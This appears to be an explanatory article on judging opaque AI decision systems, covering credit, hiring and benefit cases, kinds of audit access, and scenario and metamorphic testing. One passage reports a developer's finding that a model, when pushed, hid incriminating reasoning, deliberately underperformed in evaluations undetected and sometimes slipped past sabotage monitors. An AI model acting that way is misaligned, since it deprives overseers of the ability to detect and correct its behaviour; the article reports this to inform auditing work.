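# Scenario-based testing of opaque AI decision systems by users and auditors

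## AI decision systems, opacity and the people who must judge them

An AI decision system makes or recommends decisions about cases, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview, or which benefit claim to check. It contains a learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes from adjusting many internal numbers until its outputs fit past examples. Older programs instead follow rules that somebody wrote. The term also covers the ordinary rules and the people around the model, such as a cut-off score or the clerk who signs the letter. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) has a similarly broad scope. It covers models that score people, language models that write recommendations, and agents that carry out whole sequences of decisions on someone's behalf.

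Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow how the system got from its input to its decision. People still have to judge them, and one way is scenario testing, in which they run the system on deliberately chosen cases and compare its outputs with a stated expectation. How useful this is depends on why the system is opaque, who is judging it and what its owner lets them see.

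The definition should include the rules around the model because those rules cause some failures. During the pandemic, Togo used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to choose who would get emergency cash. The rural scheme identified 47% of poor individuals, compared with 33% under purely geographic targeting, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026). But recipients needed a phone and a valid SIM card, so the 15% of individuals in households without a phone risked exclusion however accurate the model was.

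### Credit, hiring and benefits

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in February 2025 on what explanation the agency owed her. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), does not mention a learned model, so the case is better evidence about the customer's position than about the technology.

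The hiring example is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, the first named plaintiff, alleged that companies using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 positions, HR Dive reported. In May 2025 a federal court in California let an age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) quotes the court's description of a system used to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". More than 15,000 people have since joined, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. The dispute concerns three features of the software. One compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advert, another rates how well an application fits the post, and the third searches an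 employer's records for earlier candidates worth a second look. Workday replies that its tools make no hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control, according to a statement in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Nobody has proved the allegations. In November 2026 the company asked the judge to undo the group claim.

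Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that helps pick which claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, its staff should review. The department told IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* that a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected case. The same article cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. In a written answer of October 2026, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That can be consistent with testing the model, because picking a claim for review is a milder step than referring it for fraud investigation. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes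 American states spending millions of dollars on untested systems that do a similar job, scanning food-stamp applications for likely mistakes.

The software's influence on decisions varies. In Austria, the automated assessment almost entirely determined the decision, while Workday and the DWP both insist that a person decides. How reassuring this is depends on how often that person overrules the software, and neither organisation's statement gives a figure.

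### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical training, and a mismatch between how a learned model works and how people reason. Much of the later writing on opacity starts from this paper.

Owners who choose to keep a system secret commonly give two justifications, preventing gaming and protecting trade secrets. Gaming means that people who know the criteria might win outcomes they do not deserve. The DWP, for example, keeps some of its model's criteria confidential to protect the integrity of the benefit system. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both justifications can be legitimate but distrust them, because a decision-maker with a biased or badly designed system has every reason to make the same arguments. They propose looking at error rates, which the owner can publish without revealing much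 about the system. They say that if the errors fall mostly on one group or in one direction, the owner should have to disclose more or show why it should not.

A system can be opaque to someone because they lack the training to understand it. A refused applicant who has never programmed would find the system just as opaque after receiving its full source code. Hiring an expert can solve this problem, at least in principle.

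Experts cannot fix what *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on medical AI, calls "cognitive mismatch". A large model turns an input into an output through an enormous number of small multiplications and additions. Anyone could check one of these steps with a calculator, but no single step corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a reason, and there are too many to go through. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts the size of current language models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) and argues that even full access to them may not reveal what caused a specific output. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), which asks how victims could prove that an AI system harmed them, describes experts, and even a system's own makers, who have the code, the parameters and the data but still find it difficult or impossible to say how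 these combine into a decision.

There is some disagreement about how much the mismatch matters. Cofone and Strandburg think that people often overstate it, because the owner of even the most inscrutable model can disclose a great deal about it, including its training data, the goal its designers set and how often it errs. This seems partly right. Those facts help someone judge the system as a whole, but they do not give a refused applicant the steps that led to her refusal, so the mismatch remains for her.

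Burrell separated the sources because a remedy for one does not fix another. A court order can end secrecy without removing the mismatch. Several sources can also occur in a single system. A bank, for example, may keep secret a model that its own staff cannot understand. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends the list to six for AI governance, adding, among others, strategic behaviour by the governed system itself.

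A description of a system as "opaque" is incomplete unless it says to whom. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Burrell's paper to argue that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, and that even a person with the right training may be unable to understand a model in practice because it has too many connections to examine. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates "prediction opacity", which concerns how a finished model gets from input to output, from "learning opacity", which concerns how training produced that model. An applicant refused by an AI system mostly has a problem with prediction opacity.

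### Traceability, transparency and explanation

Transparency concerns what a system's owner discloses, such as documents, code, data or error rates. An explanation is a statement about a decision. A decision is traceable if someone can follow and check the steps that led to it. Discussions of AI regulation often conflate the three, but a system can do well on one while failing on the others.

In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A company could therefore be entirely transparent without explaining its decision. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change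 in her data would have led to a different result. That would be a useful explanation, but she would have to take it on trust because she cannot rerun the assessment with different data.

Disclosure can also be partial. When a company claims a trade secret, the Court wants the information to go to a regulator or judge, who then decides how much the customer may see. The system is then transparent to that regulator or judge but may not be to the customer.

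*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites a report by NIST, the American standards institute, under which an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the process behind it. A clear and courteous letter explaining a decision can fail that requirement, and a recipient who cannot trace how the decision was made will have trouble noticing.

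### Who has to judge, and what they must decide

The operator relies on the system's output at work, such as a DWP official looking at a claim the system has selected or a recruiter with a ranked list of candidates. The operator has to decide whether to accept a particular output, and usually has the case file to check it against.

The affected person is the one whose case the system decides, and has to choose whether to contest the result. She knows her own circumstances better than anyone and typically knows nothing about how the system treated other people. She may not even know that a system was involved: experts whom Boursorama cites think that this could be why there have been so few lawsuits over hiring software. For the EU court, enabling her to understand and challenge the decision is the whole purpose of the explanation. (Operators and affected persons both count as users.)

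An auditor examines the system against a stated standard and reports to others. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that the standard can come from a law, a standards body or a set of ethical principles. The choice of standard determines what the auditor measures. New York City, for instance, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors may work inside or outside the organisation, but their independence matters most; Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's check of its own product an evaluation. He also stresses that an audit does not itself hold anyone to account; it produces information that a regulator, a court or the public must then act on.

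The auditor's question is about the whole run of decisions, while the other two are each about a single decision. If the standard tolerates one wrong refusal in fifty, a system can meet it and still have wronged the applicant who is deciding whether to appeal. Proving that her refusal was wrong would not show that the system fails the standard, either. Evidence that helps one of these people may therefore be almost useless to another.

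### Four kinds of access

What anyone can find out also depends on what the owner permits. Casper and colleagues adapt a vocabulary from software testing:

- Black-box access is permission to submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds some limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word.
- White-box access opens the model fully. The examiner can read its weights (the learned internal numbers) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input), and can train it further to see what changes.
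- Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built the system and how they use it: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues also describe an in-between arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the examiner may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it.

Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model, not a higher level of it. Someone who has only the documents cannot run a test case, and someone who has all the model's weights still cannot inspect the data used to train it. PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims* quotes a complaint by British members of Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions had not made clear how many claims for Universal Credit advances an algorithm had reviewed. That number is a fact about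 deployment, so querying the model would not reveal it.

A person affected by a decision normally sees only one input and one output, both her own, which is less than black-box access. An operator may be able to re-enter a case with a detail changed. Auditors get the access they can negotiate or that the law gives them, and whether black-box access is enough for an audit is disputed.

### A loan system with a known rule

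With a real opaque system nobody can check whether a method of testing found the truth, because nobody has the truth to compare it with. An invented system avoids the problem. Suppose that a lender trained a model on past loans and that training happened to produce a rule short enough to write down:

$$S = I + 2Y - 10\,BT$$

Here $I$ is the applicant's income in thousands of euros and $Y$ is the number of years at the current address. $B$ is 1 if the applicant lives in area B and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is 1 for a temporary contract and 0 for a permanent one. The system approves the loan if the score $S$ is 60 or more.

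The last term subtracts 10 points only when someone both lives in area B and has a temporary contract. Either condition alone subtracts nothing. The combined effect is as large as that of €10,000 of income or five years at the same address.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Years at address | 7 | 7 |
| Area | B | A |
| Contract | temporary | permanent |
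| Score | 50 + 14 − 10 = 54 | 50 + 14 = 64 |
| Decision | refused | approved |

The reader can see the loan system's rule and scores, but the people who judge the system see only approvals and refusals. To them it is as opaque as a model with a trillion parameters, although only secrecy makes it so, and anyone who saw the formula could follow it. Most real models would be much harder to understand even if their inner workings were disclosed.

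Suppose the lender writes to the first applicant that she was refused for insufficient income. This is partly accurate, since €56,000 would have got her through, but the letter omits that €50,000 was enough for somebody with the same number of years at an address in area A. She does not have the formula, which would let her trace the refusal in one line of arithmetic and see the omission. Grey-box access might show her the 54, white-box access would show her the rule, and outside-the-box access might turn up the old loans from which the model learned its penalty. If she found out about the second applicant, she would know that the two of them differ in area and contract and that only the second got the loan, but she could not tell whether the area, the contract or both made the difference.

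## Why an untraceable decision is hard to judge

The argument from opacity to limited judgement has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging a decision often requires knowing its grounds (the facts about the case that moved it) as well as its output.
2. Opacity hides the grounds from the person who has to judge.
3. So that person must rely on the system's past record, on reasons that the system or its maker states, or on trust.

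The first premise includes the word "often" because people can judge some outputs without knowing the grounds for them. A shopkeeper can judge a coin-counting machine by recounting the coins. Grounds matter when nobody can check the output directly, when a law or policy forbids certain grounds, or when someone wants to know whether a good result will repeat. A loan refusal can raise all three problems. For instance, the lender cannot check the refusal directly because it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

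The second premise holds whether the cause is secrecy or the mismatch between learned models and human reasoning. Durán and Jongsma (2021) illustrate the mismatch in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* by imagining a complex algorithm halted partway through its run. They argue that nobody could explain its current state or predict the next one.

The conclusion is fairly modest. The decision may still be excellent, and how good the three substitutes are remains an open question. The conclusion is also incomplete, because a person with black-box access can test the system on new cases instead of waiting for the record to grow.

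### Two systems with the same record

Suppose a lender once gave loans to 1,000 applicants without screening them, so it knows who repaid. Six hundred of the applicants lived in area A and each earned at least €50,000. The other 400 lived in area B and each earned less. The lender now compares two systems. The income system approves anyone who earns €50,000 or more, and the postcode system approves anyone who lives in area A.

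On the past cases, both approve the same 600 people and refuse the same 400. If 570 of the 600 repaid and 160 of the 400 did, each system gets 570 approvals and 240 refusals right, which is 81%. Every other statistic matches too. Write $f$ for one system and $g$ for the other. If $f(x) = g(x)$ for every case $x$ in the record, then anything anyone calculates from those cases and decisions comes out the same for both. The systems differ only on people the record does not contain:

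| Applicant | Income system | Postcode system |
|---|---|---|
| Past, area A, €58,000 | approves | approves |
| Past, area B, €41,000 | refuses | refuses |
| New, area B, €65,000 | approves | refuses |
| New, area A, €40,000 | refuses | approves |

The postcode served as a stand-in for ability to repay because incomes happened to divide along the boundary between the areas. Real records rarely divide so neatly, but many different rules can still fit them. With eleven yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible kinds of applicant. A record that covers 1,000 of them leaves 1,048 undecided, so $2^{1048}$ different rules fit it perfectly, a number with more than 300 digits. Nearly all those rules are absurd, and training tends to favour simpler ones, but the income rule and the postcode rule are both simple, so this tendency doesn't rule out either.

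### Four judgements about one decision

Opacity does the least damage when somebody can check whether a particular output is correct without using the system. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, distinguishes two kinds of error in legal drafting. A lawyer can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but can find an omitted controlling precedent only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to the gap.

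A correct decision can still rest on forbidden grounds. If the lender's policy forbids refusing people because of where they live, the postcode system broke that policy in all 400 refusals, including the 240 that were right about repayment. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, gives a similar example, in which a credit model learns that the quality of a borrower's clothes correlates with income. The correlation may be strong, but wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll says that evaluators should reject such a model. Opacity hinders this kind of judgement most, because it requires knowing the grounds for the decision.

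Knowing the grounds for a decision also helps to predict how a system will do on unfamiliar cases. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. A doctor could not see this problem from the model's accuracy alone, but would see it immediately on learning that asthma lowered the risk score.

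The last judgement is about who is answerable for an error. Someone can be answerable even if nobody traces the decision. The lender chose to use the postcode system and can be made to answer for it. Durán and Jongsma compare this to doctors answering for mistakes with MRI scanners whose workings they could not fully explain. Finding where the fault arose is harder without a trace. When the system refuses the applicant with €65,000, the cause might be the engineer's use of postcodes as an input, the old loans, or a clerk's error in typing her income, and the engineer and the clerk can each blame one of the other causes.

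### When a good record is enough

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. A treatment that works for unknown reasons is better for patients than a well-explained one that fails. Similarly, a hospital may be harming patients if it turns down the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because its staff cannot explain it.

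Durán and Jongsma defend reliance of this sort with a theory called computational reliabilism. It borrows from reliabilism in philosophy, which holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if the process behind it mostly produces true beliefs. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, even though they cannot follow the calculation. The theory names four indicators of reliability:

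- Verification and validation compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis examines whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, for example, a poor simplification.
- A history of implementations covers failures as well as successes.
- Expert knowledge includes specialists' assessments of the system and its results.

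The theory requires more than a high score. Durán (2026, *Beyond Transparency*) discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable. He points out that Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well while getting the planets' motion wrong, and that developers can produce high accuracy by carefully choosing the data and settings.

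So under computational reliabilism, getting 81% of past cases right would not be enough to justify trusting the postcode system. Robustness analysis could expose it if somebody changed an applicant's address and checked whether the decision changed, but that would already be a scenario test. The system's makers hold most of the other evidence, and a refused applicant seldom sees it.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find Durán and Jongsma's theory only partly convincing in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. A reliable system can become unreliable when circumstances change. For example, a system may correctly treat a postcode near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer, but go on doing so after the factory closes. A recommendation for chemotherapy may also depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither doctor nor patient can find and question.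 Véliz and colleagues also note that Durán and Jongsma say their theory does not require transparency, but elsewhere call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

Durán and Jongsma argue that being justified in believing a result does not justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Two doctors accept the prediction and both want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction does not settle which of them is right. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, also treats the person who decides whether to act on a system's output as important. It finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act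 autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

The objection holds when the question is whether outputs are usually correct, at least where people can check enough of them. It is much weaker when the question is whether a decision was made on permitted grounds. A patient may not care why a correct dose is correct, but a loan applicant can legitimately complain that she was refused on grounds that aren't permitted, even if she would have defaulted.

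### Human deciders are opaque too

People often cannot trace their own decisions either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that people are often wrong about what influenced them and invent reasons afterwards. It quotes a researcher's remark that a well-dressed applicant has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven one. Even though judges must give reasons, higher courts are reluctant to overrule a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was believable.

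Zerilli and colleagues conclude that demands to inspect a system's inner workings hold software to a standard that no human meets, since nobody asks a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling. They would accept the kind of reasons people give each other, such as which factors counted most or what change would have altered the result. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or software is deciding. They support a legal right to explanation but dispute what form it should take.

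Holding algorithms to stricter transparency rules than less accurate humans may also harm social welfare, argues a team quoted in the British Psychological Society's research digest. The digest adds that the algorithms' greater accuracy is an important qualifier, and that somebody has to show it is true of hiring, healthcare or punishment.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* accepts that humans are opaque but argues that AI systems are opaque in a different way. Human thinking evolved slowly and works in much the same way from person to person, so its hidden parts rarely produce anything wholly strange. AI systems come from different data and different goals, and they change quickly. Hill argues that human racism is at least predictable, while an AI system may find new ways to discriminate and to conceal it. Hill asserts this difference in stability without measuring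 it, but it fits the postcode system rather well. A loan officer prejudiced against area B would probably still notice an income of €65,000, whereas the postcode system gives income no weight.

The argument from opacity holds even if Zerilli and colleagues are right that people and machines should meet the same standards, because it applies to both. A refusal from an officer who cannot explain it is hard to judge for the same reasons as a refusal from an opaque system. The equal-standards objection is a reason not to demand traces from software alone.

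### Opacity as a failure to specify and document

Kroll disputes the second premise. People built the system for a purpose, chose its data and decided it was good enough to use. They must have had reasons for that decision, and others can demand to see them. What Kroll calls "intensional" understanding comes from a system's goals, requirements and design, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they know the system meets them. "Extensional" understanding comes from inputs, outputs and outcomes. Since both routes are available in principle, Kroll holds that no system is wholly inscrutable.

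Kroll argues that an owner who says nobody can understand a system is often admitting to bad work. Aircraft contain very complex systems, yet their makers give robust guarantees of safety. Computers are deterministic, so engineers can build a system to reproduce any past decision if they choose to. Kroll calls putting an inadequate system to use "malpractice", and argues that calling the system inscrutable lets its makers escape that charge.

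This seems mostly right, and it matters for the postcode system. The lender's files ought to record that somebody supplied postcodes as an input, and a reviewer could object to that without tracing any refusals. Outcomes can reveal a lot too. Kroll cites the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that courts use in bail decisions, wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. But Kroll notes that this disparity follows mathematically when arrest rates differ and a score must mean the same risk for everyone. ProPublica found an unfair outcome but did not establish which facts about a person affected the score.

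Kroll concedes that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanically and that no audit is guaranteed to uncover a mechanism completely. Documents are limited too. They might show that the lender deleted the postcode column, but a model can sometimes infer the area from other facts, such as the branch where someone applied. Kroll doubts that explaining individual decisions helps much, because explanations do little about unfairness between groups or the system owner's power over the people it makes decisions about. The lender therefore cannot use the missing trace as an excuse, but the applicant still has no way to trace the decision.

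The New York courts lack the evidence needed to judge AI tools. Williams finds that the official rules and guidance expect lawyers to understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations" and call for error rates and lists of tasks to avoid, but this information does not exist. To rely on a tool sensibly, people would need to know how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure. Existing studies measure only how often particular tools failed at particular times. In place of this evidence, institutions offer training, checklists and instructions to review carefully. Approval from the courts' technology division means that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a given task. Legal aid offices are left to track their own error rates, and at least one judge improvised reliability experiments while deciding a case. Nothing about neural networks prevents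 people from gathering the missing evidence, which supports Kroll's complaint.

### Why stated reasons do not restore the trace

Suppose the postcode system comes with a program that sends every refused applicant a letter stating that her income is below €50,000. The statement is true for all 400 past refusals, and it would have been a sufficient ground for refusal under the income system. But the postcode system did not refuse anyone for that reason, and comparing the 400 letters with the 400 files would not reveal this. The statement is first false when the applicant with an income of €65,000 receives the letter.

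A stated reason for a decision is another output, and it may not match what produced the decision. Some explanation tools try to close this gap. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the opaque system's behaviour around a single case. If the system predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and their co-authors, quoted in HealthExec, point out that with such tools the opaque function "remains the basis" for the decision. Durán and Jongsma add that a user who trusts the explanation needs grounds for believing that it represents the system correctly, and that the explaining program can be opaque as well.

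An approximate explanation can still be useful to a user who has no trace of the decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that post hoc explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Experiments can test whether they do by measuring what people can predict after seeing an explanation.

Stated reasons also persuade people more than they should. Zerilli and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. Others let them in more readily when they added "because I have to make copies", which gave no reason for them to go first. Kroll warns that a system can attach explanations to its wrong answers too, and that people give misleading explanations extra weight because they readily believe machines. Véliz and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate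 how reliable decision-support systems are. Trust in a system is therefore not evidence for its decision when records and reasons are lacking.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text, which researchers call the chain of thought, may not show how they reached the answer. The model produces the text piece by piece, and before each piece it carries out a long calculation on internal numbers that never appear as words. Earlier text feeds into later calculations, so the written reasoning can affect the answer, but so can anything else in the input, even if the reasoning never mentions it. A model could write two sensible paragraphs about an applicant's income and then refuse the application because of the address.

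OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's safety documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

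These results mostly come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. They show that the written reasoning can leave out important information, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The tests also did not involve loans or benefits. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. A model whose reasoning is harder to read can therefore still be better behaved, although outsiders have less evidence with which to check it.

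AI models' reasoning may become even harder to trace. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of the work can happen before any word appears. Several safety experts told Fortune they mainly feared the precedent this sets, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI says the results underline the need for auditing techniques that go beyond examining the chain of thought.

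## What a scenario test is and what its result shows

A scenario test consists of a starting case, a change to that case, and an expectation about the output. In the invented loan system, the second applicant earns €50,000, has lived for seven years at an address in area A and has a permanent contract, and the system approves him. A tester might take him as the starting case, raise his income to €55,000 and expect another approval. If the system refuses him, it fails the test.

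The starting case can be a real file or an invented person. The tester can change one fact, several, or none. If nothing changes, the expectation is about what the system should do with the starting case. Testers should write down their expectation before they run the system, because almost any output looks reasonable to someone who sees it first and then thinks up a justification.

An expectation is a human judgement about what the system should do. It can come from a law, the lender's policy, the maker's claims or common sense, and it can be mistaken. When a system fails a test, the tester has to consider whether the expectation was wrong.

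### Average scores, monitoring and audits

An average score measures how often a system was right on a sample of past cases. The income system and the postcode system both scored 81%, so the average could not distinguish them, but a single invented applicant from area B with a high income can. However, an average score can estimate how often a system errs on real applicants, which scenario tests cannot do. Testers pick scenarios because they are revealing, and these may be rare in practice, so a system that fails 30% of them could have a much lower error rate on real applicants, or a higher one.

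Monitoring means watching the system's decisions in use. It covers the cases that arrive and is a good way to notice that circumstances have changed. But nobody controls how real applicants differ, whereas a tester can invent two who differ in only one respect.

An audit is broader than a scenario test because it judges the system against a standard and reports the result. ISO 19011, the international standard on auditing, requires the process to be systematic, independent and documented. An auditor may use scenario tests as evidence, along with documents and interviews, but must also decide how many failures are too many. Laws and technical standards rarely specify that number.

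If the cases are fixed in advance, the lender can run them for the auditor and send back the decisions, which protects the lender's trade secrets. The auditor then has to trust that the lender ran the cases honestly, and cannot follow up a surprising result straight away.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A tester needs something to compare an output with in order to mark it right or wrong. Software testers call this a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. The problem is severe for loan decisions, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and an applicant invented for a test has no repayment outcome. It also often arises with language models, because a question or a request for a summary may have many acceptable answers.

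Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing outputs with each other. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). The tester states an expected relation (called a metamorphic relation in the technical literature), which is a rule about how outputs should differ or stay the same between related inputs. Suppose a program squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know 7,919 squared can still run the program on 7,919 and −7,919, and knows that something is wrong if the answers differ.

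Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write an expected relation as an implication:

$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

Here $f$ is the system, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the inputs, $R_i$ is the relation between the inputs, and $R_o$ is the relation the outputs must then satisfy. For the income test, $R_i$ holds if $x_2$ is identical to $x_1$ except for a higher income. $R_o$ holds unless the system approves $x_1$ and refuses $x_2$.

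*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides metamorphic testing into four steps. The tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the expected relation. In a scenario test, the source input is the starting case and the transformation is the change made to it.

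A violation counts as evidence of an error because the relation must hold if the system decides correctly about the applicant at both incomes. When it doesn't hold, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but the tester can't tell which, and the mistake may be the approval at €50,000. Satisfying the relation doesn't show that the decisions are correct, since a system that wrongly refuses a good applicant at both incomes also satisfies it.

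The method also takes little work, because a tester who has defined one relation can apply it to any number of source inputs without knowing the right answer for any of them. *From Untestable to Testable* suggests that this could scale to millions of tests, and names Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used metamorphic testing.

### Three kinds of expectation

In some cases the right decision is so clear that the oracle problem does not arise, and the tester can state a minimum that the system must get right. Suppose the lender's policy is that nobody earning under €10,000 may have the loan. The tester takes the second applicant and cuts his income to €5,000. His score is 5 + 14 = 19, and the system correctly refuses him. The tester then also changes his time at his address from seven years to 28. His score rises to 5 + 56 = 61, and the system approves him, although his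 income is still only €5,000. The first case alone would not have shown that the rule adds points for years at an address without limit, which nobody would guess from the lender's letters.

A tester can also expect the output to stay the same when the input changes. For example, renaming the applicant should not change the decision. The loan system will always pass this test because its formula does not use names. A language model that reads an application letter might fail, since the name is part of the text it processes. Matched-pair audits of bias often use this kind of expectation. If the lender's policy also forbids decisions based on where people live, the tester can move the first applicant from area B to area A and expect no change. Her score rises from 54 to 64 and the refusal becomes an approval, so the system fails the test.

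A tester can also expect the output to change in only one direction, if at all. For example, higher income must not turn an approval into a refusal. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) defines a weak and a strong version of this expectation. In the weak version, everything except income stays the same. In the strong version, the applicant with more income must do at least as well even if other facts differ. The loan system satisfies the weak version because the score always rises with income. It violates the strong version. An applicant in area A with €55,000 who has only just moved in scores 55 and is refused, while the second applicant got the loan on €50,000. If the lender intends years at the address to count, the problem is the tester's choice of the strong version, not the system.

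Sharma and Wehrheim also give an example in which a model breaks a one-direction rule that its training data obeyed. Among the five past applicants they list, a longer employment contract never went with a smaller loan. A simple model trained on these five gets all of them right, but a single pair of scenarios shows the fault. For an applicant with an income of $30,000 and no children, the model recommends a high loan if the contract length is 9 and only a medium loan if it is 10.

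Developers can build some one-direction rules into a model from the start. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) treats them as an ethical norm, under which nobody should be penalized for having higher grades or a higher test score. In an experiment on law school admissions data, adding the rules for grades and test scores did not reduce the accuracy of one type of model on new cases, which was 94.89% without them and 94.97% with them.

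### CheckList

The best-known application of these ideas to language models is CheckList, a testing method and software tool. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the method from software engineering. The user draws up a table whose rows are abilities the task needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are the same three kinds of expectation, which CheckList calls minimum functionality tests, invariance tests and directional expectation tests. The user then fills as many cells as possible with tests.

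Templates make it practical to run many cases. A sentence with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing yields "I didn't love the food" and many variants. The variants matter because a model may handle "didn't" correctly but fail on "can't say I".

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment analysis products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had trained for the task on film reviews. The percentages below are failure rates. In the two tests that expect no change, a model failed only if its label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

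| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known result: "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Known result: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
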